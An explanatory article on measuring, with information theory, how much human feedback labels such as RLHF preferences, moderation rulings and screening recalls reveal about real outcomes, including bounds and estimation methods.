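# How much human feedback labels tell us about real outcomes, and how to measure it

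## What it means for a feedback label to carry information

A feedback label is a recorded human verdict on an item, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, a vote for one of two answers, a moderator's ruling that a post breaks the rules, or a radiologist's judgment that a scan looks suspicious. People collect these labels as stand-ins for outcomes that are slower or harder to observe, such as whether the answer solved the problem, whether the post hurt anyone, or whether the patient had cancer. How much a label reveals about its outcome is an empirical question, and the answer can be expressed in bits, the unit of information used in information theory.

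In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two step-by-step plans for each question, asked people which plan would help them more, and then gave each person one of the two at random to work from. One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets in every game. Most people voted for a plan that adds up the points from three-pointers over all 15 games and divides at the end, rather than one that works per game from the start. But solvers who followed the more popular plan reached the right answer on their first try 30 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the other plan. Each plan in the experiment had only about seven solvers on average, so the figures for a single question are rough.

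### Label, judged quality and outcome

The label here is the vote. The judged quality is what voters were trying to assess, which is how useful the plan would be to someone working through it. The outcome is whether a solver then got the answer right. Everyday talk about "feedback" doesn't distinguish these three, and errors can enter between the vote and the judged quality or between the judged quality and the outcome.

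Some errors come from how raters judge quality. A rater can skim, misread the instructions or favour what is familiar. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the losing basketball plan suffered because people are usually taught to add before they divide. Labels can also change while the items stay the same. Meta estimates how common forbidden content is on Facebook and Instagram by having reviewers label samples of content. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in one quarter, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

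Other errors arise between the quality and the outcome. One trivia question asked where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Voters liked a plan that called for a single web search, but when a solver ran that search, the tool returned an irrelevant page. Nobody could have predicted this from the text of the plan, so more careful raters would not have helped. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses the term "impossibility" for a similar problem, in which the item does not contain enough information to settle the label.

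Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling is a form of measurement, in which someone defines a concept, builds an instrument to measure it (the instructions and the rating form), applies the instrument and checks the readings. They also point out that checking is awkward because nobody would need the labels if the truth were available for every item.

An engineer would call this arrangement a noisy channel, a process that turns a true state into a signal with errors. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, trace the idea's use in medicine to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who treated patient and doctor as the two ends of a communication channel.

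### Where the labels go

In AI development the main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the early standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' choices, so that it can score new outputs in place of people. Finally they adjust the language model to earn high scores. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts and the last step used about 31,000. The last step solves

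$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training, r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and the second term is a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Nothing in the expression refers to what happened after somebody used the answer. The outcome enters only to the extent that the raters' choices carried information about it.

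Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal and cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown and that both may be wrong. Training recipes in 2026 also use a wider mix of signals than InstructGPT's did. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers train directly on the result of the check. For more general requests, they use reward models trained on preferences, some of which now come from AI systems. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public.

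Content moderation uses human labels to decide some cases, to train the models that decide others, and to evaluate both kinds of decision. Meta's *how enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, expert teams write the policies, train the models, check their performance and make the final decision in high-impact cases, such as appeals by people who have lost their accounts.

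In a clinic, the label usually triggers an action. In the breast-screening data used in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the label is whether a woman was called back for further tests, and the outcome is whether she had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either noticed an abnormality, a consensus conference decided whether to call her back.

### Counting the bits

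Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs, raters approve or disapprove of each one, and someone later finds out which outputs worked. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Disapproved | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The base rate is the share of items with the outcome before anyone looks at a label, here 200 out of 400, or 50 percent. Raters approve 75 percent of the successes. They also approve 90 of the 200 failures, which gives a false positive rate of 45 percent. (In medicine a "positive" means a sign of disease, so there the false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the test flags.)

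A developer who sees an approval wants the reverse probability, which is the chance of success given the label. Of the 240 approved outputs, 150 (62.5 percent) succeeded, compared with 50 of the 160 disapproved outputs (31.25 percent). Approved outputs succeeded twice as often, which seems like a strong signal.

Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. For an outcome with probability p it is

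$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which comes to one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains it as average surprise: the more confident people already are, the less the truth will surprise them when it arrives. Before any label, success in the table is a coin toss, so the entropy is 1 bit. After an approval it is H(0.625), or 0.954 bits. After a disapproval it is H(0.3125), or 0.896 bits. Approvals make up 60 percent of the labels, so the average uncertainty left over is 0.6 × 0.954 + 0.4 × 0.896 = 0.931 bits.

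The mutual information between label and outcome is the average number of bits by which seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Here it is 1 − 0.931, or about 0.07 bits, so the labels remove about 7 percent of the original uncertainty.

The label carries little information even though approval doubles the chance of success, because entropy is nearly flat around even odds and falls steeply only near 0 or 1. An outcome with a 62.5 percent chance is almost as uncertain as one with a 50 percent chance. A small amount of information can still be useful. Using only approved outputs raises the success rate from 50 to 62.5 percent, and whether that matters depends on the stakes, which information theory doesn't measure. As Benish remarks, learning that a patient with a 50–50 chance has died conveys exactly as much information as learning that a coin came up heads.

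Real labels can carry similar amounts of information. Benish analyzes a study of 1,057 patients with a suspected blood clot in the deep veins, 190 of whom had one. The initial uncertainty about whether a patient had a clot was 0.680 bits. An index that used the patient's history and a physical examination to sort people into low, moderate and high risk reduced this uncertainty by 0.111 bits, about 16 percent. A blood test reduced it by 0.125 bits. Together they reduced it by 0.197 bits, less than the sum, because they provided some of the same information. The index therefore added 0.072 bits for someone who already had the blood result. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a label adds about the outcome beyond other known facts. It is often the number that matters in practice, since most people who consult a label already know something else about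 the case.

The form of a label also affects how much information it carries. Benish gives a hypothetical test whose graded result carries 0.106 bits about a disease. Reducing the result to a yes or no at the best possible cutoff leaves 0.071 bits, a loss of a third. RLHF pipelines often make the same reduction. Lambert describes early work in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but developers trained the reward model only on which response they chose. How much information this discards depends on whether the raters' gradations reflected real differences.

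### Why accuracy misleads when the base rate is extreme

The raters in the table are right about 260 of 400 outputs, an accuracy of 65 percent. Suppose the same raters judged a better AI system, whose outputs succeed 95 percent of the time, and still approved 75 percent of successes and 45 percent of failures. Their accuracy would rise to 74 percent, but the mutual information between their labels and the outcomes would fall from 0.07 bits to 0.014. It would fall because there is less uncertainty to resolve when outputs nearly always succeed. A rater who approved every output without reading it would be 95 percent accurate, but their labels would give no information about which outputs succeeded.

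Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a clinical test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rate alone. This is a sound warning against quoting bare accuracy, but it is too strict as a rule for discarding labels, as breast screening shows. In the mammography data above, 22,673 screens led to the recall of 3.1 percent of the women, about 700 people. Doctors found 115 cancers after recall, and another 15 came to light within a year, five of them in women who had also been recalled. If every recall without cancer counts as a mistake, the programme was right about 97 percent of the time. Recalling nobody would have been right 99.4 percent of the time but would have found no cancers. The programme does better when measured in bits. The initial uncertainty about cancer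 was about 0.05 bits per woman, and the recall decision removed close to half of it, while recalling nobody would have removed none.

Base rates in content moderation are even more lopsided. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In a sample with that base rate, a moderator who let everything through would be right 99.8 percent of the time, and even a perfect moderator could supply only about 0.02 bits per item. We can learn little about a moderator from such a low figure alone, so a count of bits should be reported with the initial entropy.

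### Reliability, predictive validity and calibration

Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same label, whether from different raters or from the same rater at different times. Predictive validity is how well labels predict the outcome they stand for. Labels can be reliable but predict the outcome badly. In the basketball vote, for example, most voters agreed on the worse plan. Harvey and colleagues found that teams that commission labels still use agreement as their main sign of quality, largely because it is easy to compute and needs no outcome data.

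Calibration is how closely the probabilities people infer from labels match how often the outcomes occur. A developer who knows that raters approve 75 percent of successes might take an approval to mean a 75 percent chance of success. In the table, that chance is 62.5 percent, so the developer is overconfident, but this error doesn't change how much information the labels carry.

Predictive validity always refers to a particular outcome, which people do not always name. Harvey and colleagues cite a project in which annotators marked the emotions on faces in video moment by moment, while practitioners judged the labels by whether a model trained on them could detect whether a person was generally sad. Good performance on that task would not establish whether the labels correctly captured the emotions at each moment.

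A label can be informative about one outcome and uninformative about another. Suppose the developer also records whether the user came back the next day after each of the 400 outputs. If users returned after 120 of the 240 approved outputs and 80 of the 160 disapproved ones, the chance of return is 50 percent whether or not the rater approved. The same approvals that carry 0.07 bits of information about success then carry none about return. The AI-written plans showed a similar pattern. On the math questions, people's votes matched the preferences of OpenAI's model GPT-4o 67 percent of the time, but they matched the plan that actually helped people 52 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

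## What the noisy-channel theory predicts

The bit counts above relied on known outcomes. Information theory also sets limits that apply before anyone has collected outcomes, because they follow from how raters produce labels. An item has some quality that affects the outcome, such as whether a plan's arithmetic is sound. A rater reads the item, judges that quality, and records the judgment as a label. The item's quality can influence the label only through the judgment.

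### What the rater never perceived

For a chain like this, a theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much information can reach the end. If Q is the quality, J the judgment and L the label, and I stands for mutual information, then

$$I(Q;L) \le \min\{I(Q;J),\; I(J;L)\}$$

Suppose half the outputs in a batch are good, and a rater correctly judges whether an output is good 80 percent of the time. The rater's judgment then carries 0.278 bits of information about quality. If the rater also clicks the wrong button 10 percent of the time, the recorded label matches the quality only 74 percent of the time and carries 0.173 bits. A better form could recover the 0.105 bits lost to misclicks. But no form, statistical correction or reward model can get more than 0.278 bits per output from this rater's labels, because the labels depend on quality only through the rater's judgment.

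The trivia plan about the Auckland Aces is an extreme case. Voters' judgments contained no information about the web search that would fail, so their votes could not contain any either.

The inequality limits only the information that comes through the label. A reward model that can check the arithmetic independently has another source of information, as does a developer who hires a second rater with different expertise.

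### A floor on error

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses this idea to derive a lower limit on how often an AI system must get things wrong. In its model, what people actually want (U) shapes their internal judgment (H), which in turn shapes the feedback they give (Y). This happens in a context (S), such as the user's prompt, that the learner can also see.

Each step has a capacity. The cognitive capacity is the most information about U that the judgment can contain, given the ways people can judge. The articulation capacity is the most information about the judgment that the feedback can convey. Cao takes the smaller of the two in each context and averages over contexts to get a total capacity C. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback cannot carry more than C bits about the target. Engineers usually define capacity as a maximum over every possible input, but Cao computes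 it for the mix of targets at hand. C would therefore change with the task and isn't a fixed property of a person.

The proof treats learning as a guessing game. There are M possible targets, each with an action that suits it. A suitable action loses at most ε, and any action that misses the target loses at least ε + Δ, where Δ is the extra loss from missing and the greatest possible loss is 1. Every target is equally likely, so the learner starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty. The learner sees the feedback and chooses an action, which we treat as a guess at the target. If the guess is wrong with probability P, the average loss R is at least (ε + Δ)P.

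Fano's inequality then gives a minimum for P. Feedback that carries I bits leaves log₂ M − I bits of uncertainty. To clear up the rest, the learner would need to find out whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit, and then, only if it was wrong, which other target was correct, which takes at most log₂ M bits. So

$$\log_2 M - I \;\le\; 1 + P\log_2 M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P \ge 1 - \frac{I+1}{\log_2 M}$$

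Since I can't exceed C, the average loss satisfies

$$R \;\ge\; (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive.

Suppose an assistant has to identify which of 1,024 things a user wants, and the feedback carries 4 bits. The initial uncertainty is 10 bits, so the assistant fails at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or half, of the time. The actual failure rate depends on what information those 4 bits contain. If the user names the right target half the time and otherwise names one of the other 1,023 at random, the feedback carries almost exactly 4 bits and the assistant fails half the time. If the user reliably sorts the targets into 16 groups of 64, the feedback also carries 4 bits, but the assistant has to guess within a group and fails 63 times out of 64.

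The formula also gives the minimum capacity needed for a given error rate. Keeping the failure rate at or below 10 percent requires at least 8 bits with 1,024 targets and at least 17 bits with about a million (2²⁰). Cao concludes that systems meant to serve many people with differing values need richer feedback.

The floor is much weaker for the judgments that raters most often make. With only two candidates, it is zero at any capacity. For ranking ten items, Cao measures loss as the share of pairs in the wrong order, and two different rankings may differ on only one of the 45 pairs. With 4 bits of feedback, the floor is therefore an average error of only 1.7 percent of pairs. The floor also assumes the learner starts with no idea which target is right. If a model could already rule out all but 24 of the 1,024 candidates, the floor with 4 bits of feedback would be zero, and language models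 learn a great deal about what people usually want before they are trained on any ratings.

Cao pairs the floor with a loose upper limit on error. One term in that limit is only guaranteed to be at most √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). At 4 bits, the term could be as high as 1.18, which is more than the greatest possible loss. Nobody has measured C for real raters, and Cao lists doing so as a priority for future work.

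### When more labels help

Cao's floor doesn't depend on the number of labels in the dataset, and Cao infers that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". This is true in the setting of the proof, where every target is drawn afresh and the learner gets one piece of feedback about it. The other labels are about other targets. Once we know how people express themselves in general, knowing what a thousand other users wanted doesn't help us infer a particular user's wishes from that user's feedback.

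This no longer holds if several people give feedback on the same target and their errors are independent. Then n labels can carry up to n times C bits. In the example with 1,024 targets, a second 4-bit label lowers the floor from 50 percent to 10 percent, and a third removes it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a similar Fano bound for identifying one reward function from many comparisons, where the information from successive labels also adds up. This is closer to how developers use RLHF, since they hope that votes on different prompts all give information about the same general standards of a good answer.

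Independent errors average out quickly. If each rater is right 65 percent of the time about a yes-or-no question, a majority of 11 raters is right 85 percent of the time and a majority of 101 is right 99.9 percent of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting.

Now suppose that all raters are wrong about the same 20 percent of outputs, perhaps because those outputs are fluent but wrong in ways only a specialist would notice. On the other outputs, each rater is right 65 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 101 raters will be right about almost 80 percent of all outputs, and even a million raters can't raise that above 80 percent.

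*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that this is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. The jurors' votes depend on whether the defendant is guilty only through the evidence they share. By the data-processing inequality, all the votes together therefore can't carry more information about guilt than the evidence does. Adding jurors gives a better reading of what the evidence suggests, but that reading will be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

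Raters can also share beliefs that affect their votes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly should favour the cliff road, while a rater who expects it to make mistakes should favour the inland road. In the paper's study with human participants, changing what people believed about the system's abilities shifted their preferences. If a developer's instructions give every rater the same exaggerated idea of what the system can do, hiring more raters will not cancel the error.

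Cao's conclusion holds only if the total information about a target stays fixed as labels accumulate. This is roughly true when raters all see the same inadequate evidence or share a blind spot, but not when their errors are independent.

In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks the better answer equal β times the difference in quality, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer shown. The multiplier β represents the rater's attention. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows in proportion to 1/β², so raters who pay half as much attention must supply about four times as many labels. More labels can therefore make up for partial inattention, but not for a β of zero, because the raters' choices then don't depend on quality.

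Xing also points out that raters may split evenly when two answers are equally good or when one is much better in a way they didn't notice. In both cases the votes look like coin tosses, with an entropy of one bit each, so a label's entropy doesn't indicate how much information it carries.

### What an order leaves out

When a rater picks one of two answers, the label records which is better but not by how much. Xing used a perception experiment, in which the experimenters knew the right answers, to estimate how much information this leaves out. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds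 when the difference was greatest. Rating platforms could easily record response times, but the result may not carry over to them because judging the angle of a bar is much simpler than judging an essay.

The size of a difference in quality matters whenever improving one answer makes another worse. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in its initial training and a rule that assigns each query to a strategy. Later training, such as RLHF, changes only the rule. The model can't tell every query apart, so it has to use one strategy for many queries that would ideally get different ones. Zhao and colleagues also assume that raters can make an unlimited number of comparisons, between any two strategies on any query, without error.

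Their first example has three queries that the model can't tell apart and three strategies. These utilities, which measure how good each strategy's answer is, fit the example:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. Earlier researchers had shown that standard RLHF in effect picks the Borda winner, which here is A. But C is the best strategy overall, because on every query it is nearly as good as the top-ranked strategy. If C's utility were 0.1 on every query, the raters would rank the strategies the same way, but A would be best. No algorithm that uses only the rankings can distinguish these two situations.

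Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any initial model and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is some set of utilities for which

$$\frac{\text{utility of the best model available}}{\text{utility of the model the algorithm produces}} \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{m}\right)$$

where m is the number of strategies and Ω means "at least in proportion to, for large m". With four times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst-case loss factor doubles. The theorem applies when there are far more possible queries than strategies or internal categories. The proof divides the queries into groups that look alike to the model but need different strategies, then borrows a construction from social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions. Researchers in that field call the ratio distortion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026),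 a survey, applies the same reasoning to groups of people, who can produce identical comparisons while differing in how much they stand to gain.

Disagreement among raters may indicate how much better one answer is than another. If 90 percent of raters prefer one answer, the gap may be large, and if 55 percent do, it may be small. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models, makes this assumption precise by treating the probability of choosing an answer as a fixed S-shaped function of the difference in reward. If this function is right, comparisons can be enough to find the best model.

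There are several reasons to doubt that it is right. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observe that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The votes look the same, but the stakes are very different. Preference datasets also usually contain only one vote on each pair, so there is no percentage to read. And Zhao and colleagues show that with a different but still plausible link between utility and votes, in which the chance of winning is proportional to utility, the worst-case loss grows with m instead of its square root. (That result allows some queries to be worth more than others, which the square-root theorem doesn't need.)

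Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example in which A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters narrowly favour A over B and A over C, but they favour B over C by five times as much in log-odds, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes ranks B first. Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 language models, collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. No set of scores fully explained the votes, but the best set lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. The votes in this dataset were therefore nearly consistent with a single ranking, though a good fit doesn't establish that the scores measure quality.

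The theorem of Zhao and colleagues is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how much loss comparisons cause in practice. It guarantees that some troublesome set of utilities exists, but users' real utilities may not resemble it. Nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real model, and the theorem omits the constant needed to convert m into an actual loss. If success is simply yes or no, raters can mostly avoid the problem by declaring ties between equally successful answers.

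Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, where a model stops to check and correct its reasoning, is one behavior that could realistically be lost. Like strategy C, it is often unnecessary on a given problem but useful across many. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human rater would. It usually chose the answer without backtracking. Because the experiment used no human raters, it is only indirect evidence about them.

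A little information about size can help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss factor below a constant if raters also answer a number of questions about size proportional to log² m. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 answers to the question of how much raters would pay to replace one answer with another, which added roughly 6 to 10 percent to the time per item. In one test, raters judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on comparisons alone, so comparisons were usually good enough in this small setting. The raters never paid anything, and the test measured whether training matched their own overall preference, which may differ from what would have helped them.

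### Comparing label formats

A label with k equally likely values carries at most log₂ k bits. This gives each format a ceiling:

| Format | Most information per label, in bits |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1 |
| Choice between two answers | 1 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2.3 |
| Choice of one category out of ten | 3.3 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 3.5 |
| Full ranking of ten answers | 21.8 |

Real labels carry far less information than these ceilings. The choices between rotated bars carried a third of a bit, and the approvals in the 400-output example carried 0.07 bits. Asking for longer rankings doesn't remove the noise. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that, even when raters rank every item each time, the number of rankings needed in the worst case grows with the variance of the noise divided by the square of the smallest utility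 gap, so halving the gap quadruples that number.

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, compare formats for labelling images. A hard label names one category ("dog"), while a soft label gives a probability for every category ("probably a dog, possibly a wolf"). They treat both as answers to questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?", each worth at most one bit. With ten categories, a hard label answers nine of these questions, because it places the image closer to the named category than to each of the others. A soft label compares every pair of categories, so it answers 45. Many of these answers follow from others. If an image is closer to "dog" than to "wolf" and closer to "wolf" than to "cat", it must be closer to "dog" than to "cat". The order of the ten categories therefore holds at most 21.8 bits rather than 45.

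Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over k categories costs k times as much as a hard label. On that assumption, the order in a soft label provides at most about 2.2 bits for the price of one hard label, which can provide 3.3, so hard labels are the better buy as long as there are new images to label. When images are scarce, a careful rater adds nothing by giving the same image a second hard label, so a soft label is worth the extra money. This matches their simulations, in which soft labels did best with few images, and hard labels became preferable as the dataset grew if cost mattered a lot.

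Richer label formats are harder to fill in, so errors may rise. Sucholutsky and colleagues treat an error as a flipped answer and reduce their count of useful answers by the share that is flipped. This overstates the information that remains. If 10 percent of yes-or-no answers are wrong and nobody knows which, each carries 0.53 bits, not the 0.9 their method implies. If half are wrong, the answers carry no information. Suppose quality has four equally common grades. A yes-or-no label that separates the top two grades from the bottom two carries 0.53 bits with 10 percent errors. A four-point rating with evenly spread errors carries 0.64 bits if 30 percent of ratings are wrong, but only 0.40 bits if 40 percent are wrong, which makes the yes-or-no label the better choice.

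The researchers found a similar trade-off in more than a million human judgments of images from a standard dataset, CIFAR-10. Making the labels softer improved how well they recovered how similar people thought the images were, but only up to a point, after which it made recovery worse. Some of the benefit of training on soft labels does not come from human knowledge. With 80 training images per category, image classifiers had an average error score (lower is better) of 1.80 with hard labels and 1.67 with soft labels made by averaging about 50 people's choices. Softening the hard labels mechanically, by spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong categories, lowered the score to 1.71.

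The benefit of a richer scale also depends on how developers combine the labels. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used some people's answers to predict the rest. A trained model needed 54 percent fewer people than simple averaging to predict equally well. When the researchers collapsed the answers to five points, the model needed 44 percent fewer, and when they collapsed them to yes or no, it had almost no advantage. To estimate how many people would answer 3 or below, averaging uses only the share of respondents who did, so it treats a 4 the same as a 10. The model was predicting other people's opinions, so the gain is in measuring what a population thinks. Those opinions could still be wrong about an outcome,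 even when recorded on a finer scale.

Formats also differ in what they lead raters to notice, which counting the possible values doesn't capture. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some people rate a language model's answers one at a time on a seven-point scale, and others compare the same answers in pairs. The two methods produced different verdicts on 58 percent of comparisons. Some disagreement was inevitable, since different people did the two tasks and a verdict could be a tie. But the disagreements also followed a pattern. Raters gave higher scores to denser answers when they saw them alone, and put more weight on accuracy when they saw two side by side.

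## Estimating the information when outcomes are known

Measuring how much a set of labels reveals about outcomes requires following up each item and recording what happened to it. The resulting dataset has one row per item, with one column for the label and another for the outcome. The analyst should decide what counts as a success, and how long to wait for it, before comparing the two columns. Otherwise, they could easily choose whichever definition makes the labels look most informative.

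### Counting from a table

If labels and outcomes take only a few values, the analyst can count how often each combination occurs and use the observed shares in place of the true probabilities. This is the plug-in estimate. If N items include n_{ℓy} with label ℓ and outcome y, it is

$$\hat I = \sum_{\ell,y}\frac{n_{\ell y}}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N\,n_{\ell y}}{n_\ell\,n_y}$$

where n_ℓ is the number of items with that label and n_y the number with that outcome. For the 400 approved and disapproved outputs in the earlier example, it comes to 0.069 bits.

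Plug-in estimates are too high on average. Suppose raters toss a coin for each output. Their approvals carry no information, but by luck they will usually approve a slightly larger share of the successes than of the failures, or the reverse, and the formula counts either imbalance as information. Mutual information can't be negative, so these errors never cancel out, as *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains. With r possible labels and s possible outcomes, the expected excess is roughly

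$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

and the usual correction is to subtract it. For the 400 outputs the excess is only 0.002 bits, which leaves 0.067. If the developer had followed up 40 outputs and found the same proportions, the plug-in estimate would still be 0.069 bits, but the expected excess would be 0.018 and the corrected estimate 0.051. Finer labels have the same effect as fewer items. With a rating from 0 to 10 in place of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the expected excess for 400 outputs is also 0.018 bits.

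The correction matters most when labels carry little information about outcomes. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, considers how much a driver's age group (one of three) reveals about the severity of their insurance claims (one of four grades). The probabilities in the example are known, and the true value is 0.014 bits. With 100 drivers, the plug-in estimate is too high by about 0.043 bits on average, three times the true value. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers it optional from 500. But with 500 drivers the estimate is still too high by 0.009 bits on average, more than half the true value, so the correction is worth making there too.

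The formula assumes that every combination of label and outcome appears in the data. When some don't, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (r−1)(s−1) with the effective degrees of freedom, a smaller number based on the combinations that did occur.

### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test checks whether chance alone could explain an estimate. The analyst shuffles the label column, so that outputs get labels that raters gave to other outputs, and recalculates the mutual information. Repeating this a thousand times gives a good approximation of the distribution of values expected by chance. If ten of the thousand shuffled values are at least as high as the real estimate, the p-value is about 1 percent. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain cells, used 100 shuffles per cell and counted a cell as informative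 only if the real value exceeded all 100 shuffled values.

A chi-square test is a shortcut when every combination of label and outcome is fairly common. If labels carry no information, the plug-in estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 follows a chi-square distribution with (r−1)(s−1) degrees of freedom. With two labels and two outcomes, chance alone produces a value above 3.84, the usual threshold, only 5 percent of the time. The 400 outputs give 38.2, and the 40 outputs with the same proportions give 3.82, just below the threshold.

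The shuffling should account for how people collected the data. For example, if one rater got easy tasks and approved nearly everything, that rater's approvals will correlate with success even if the rater never read an output. Shuffling labels only within each rater's own items removes this effect.

Some researchers also estimate the bias as the average of the shuffled estimates and subtract it, but this can remove too much. According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, the method works well when the true information is low but underestimates it somewhat when it is high. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, explain that bias falls as information rises because an informative signal makes some combinations very unlikely, and bias grows with the number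 of combinations that can occur. Shuffling makes those combinations possible again, so the shuffled data are more biased than the real data.

An analyst can use a bootstrap to estimate a range for the amount of information, which a p-value doesn't provide. The analyst draws 400 rows at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, recalculates the estimate, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form an approximate interval. This interval would run from roughly 0.03 to 0.12 bits for the 400 outputs, and from almost zero to more than 0.25 bits for the 40 outputs.

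Bootstrap intervals are slightly too high and will almost never include zero, because the original table already contains some chance imbalance and every resample adds more. The permutation test is therefore better for judging whether the labels carry any information. The bootstrap also treats rows as independent. If 20 raters judged 20 outputs each, the analyst should resample whole raters rather than individual labels, because 400 labels from 20 people give less information about raters in general than 400 labels from 400 people.

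### Labels too varied to count

Counting fails for free text. If 400 outputs each receive a different written comment, every comment occurs once, so each one appears to determine its outcome. The plug-in estimate is then the full 1 bit, even if the comments are gibberish. The bias formula would subtract 0.72 bits and leave 0.28. That result is also meaningless, because the formula assumes many items per label.

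The alternative is to measure how much a label, such as a comment, helps a model predict the outcome. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of an 80 percent chance of success has a log loss of 0.32 bits if the output succeeds and 2.32 bits if it fails. The analyst trains one model to predict outcomes with the comments and another without them, then compares their average log loss on items that neither model saw in training. If the average is 1 bit per item without the comments and 0.9 bits with them, the comments supplied about 0.1 bits per item. Separate test items are essential because a flexible model can memorise which comment went with which outcome.

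Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the quantity that this method estimates. They call it predictive 𝒱-information, where 𝒱 is the set of models that the analyst is prepared to use. Writing Y for the outcome, L for the label and ∅ for no label,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid L)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[L](Y)\big]$$

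$$I_{\mathcal V}(L\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid L)$$

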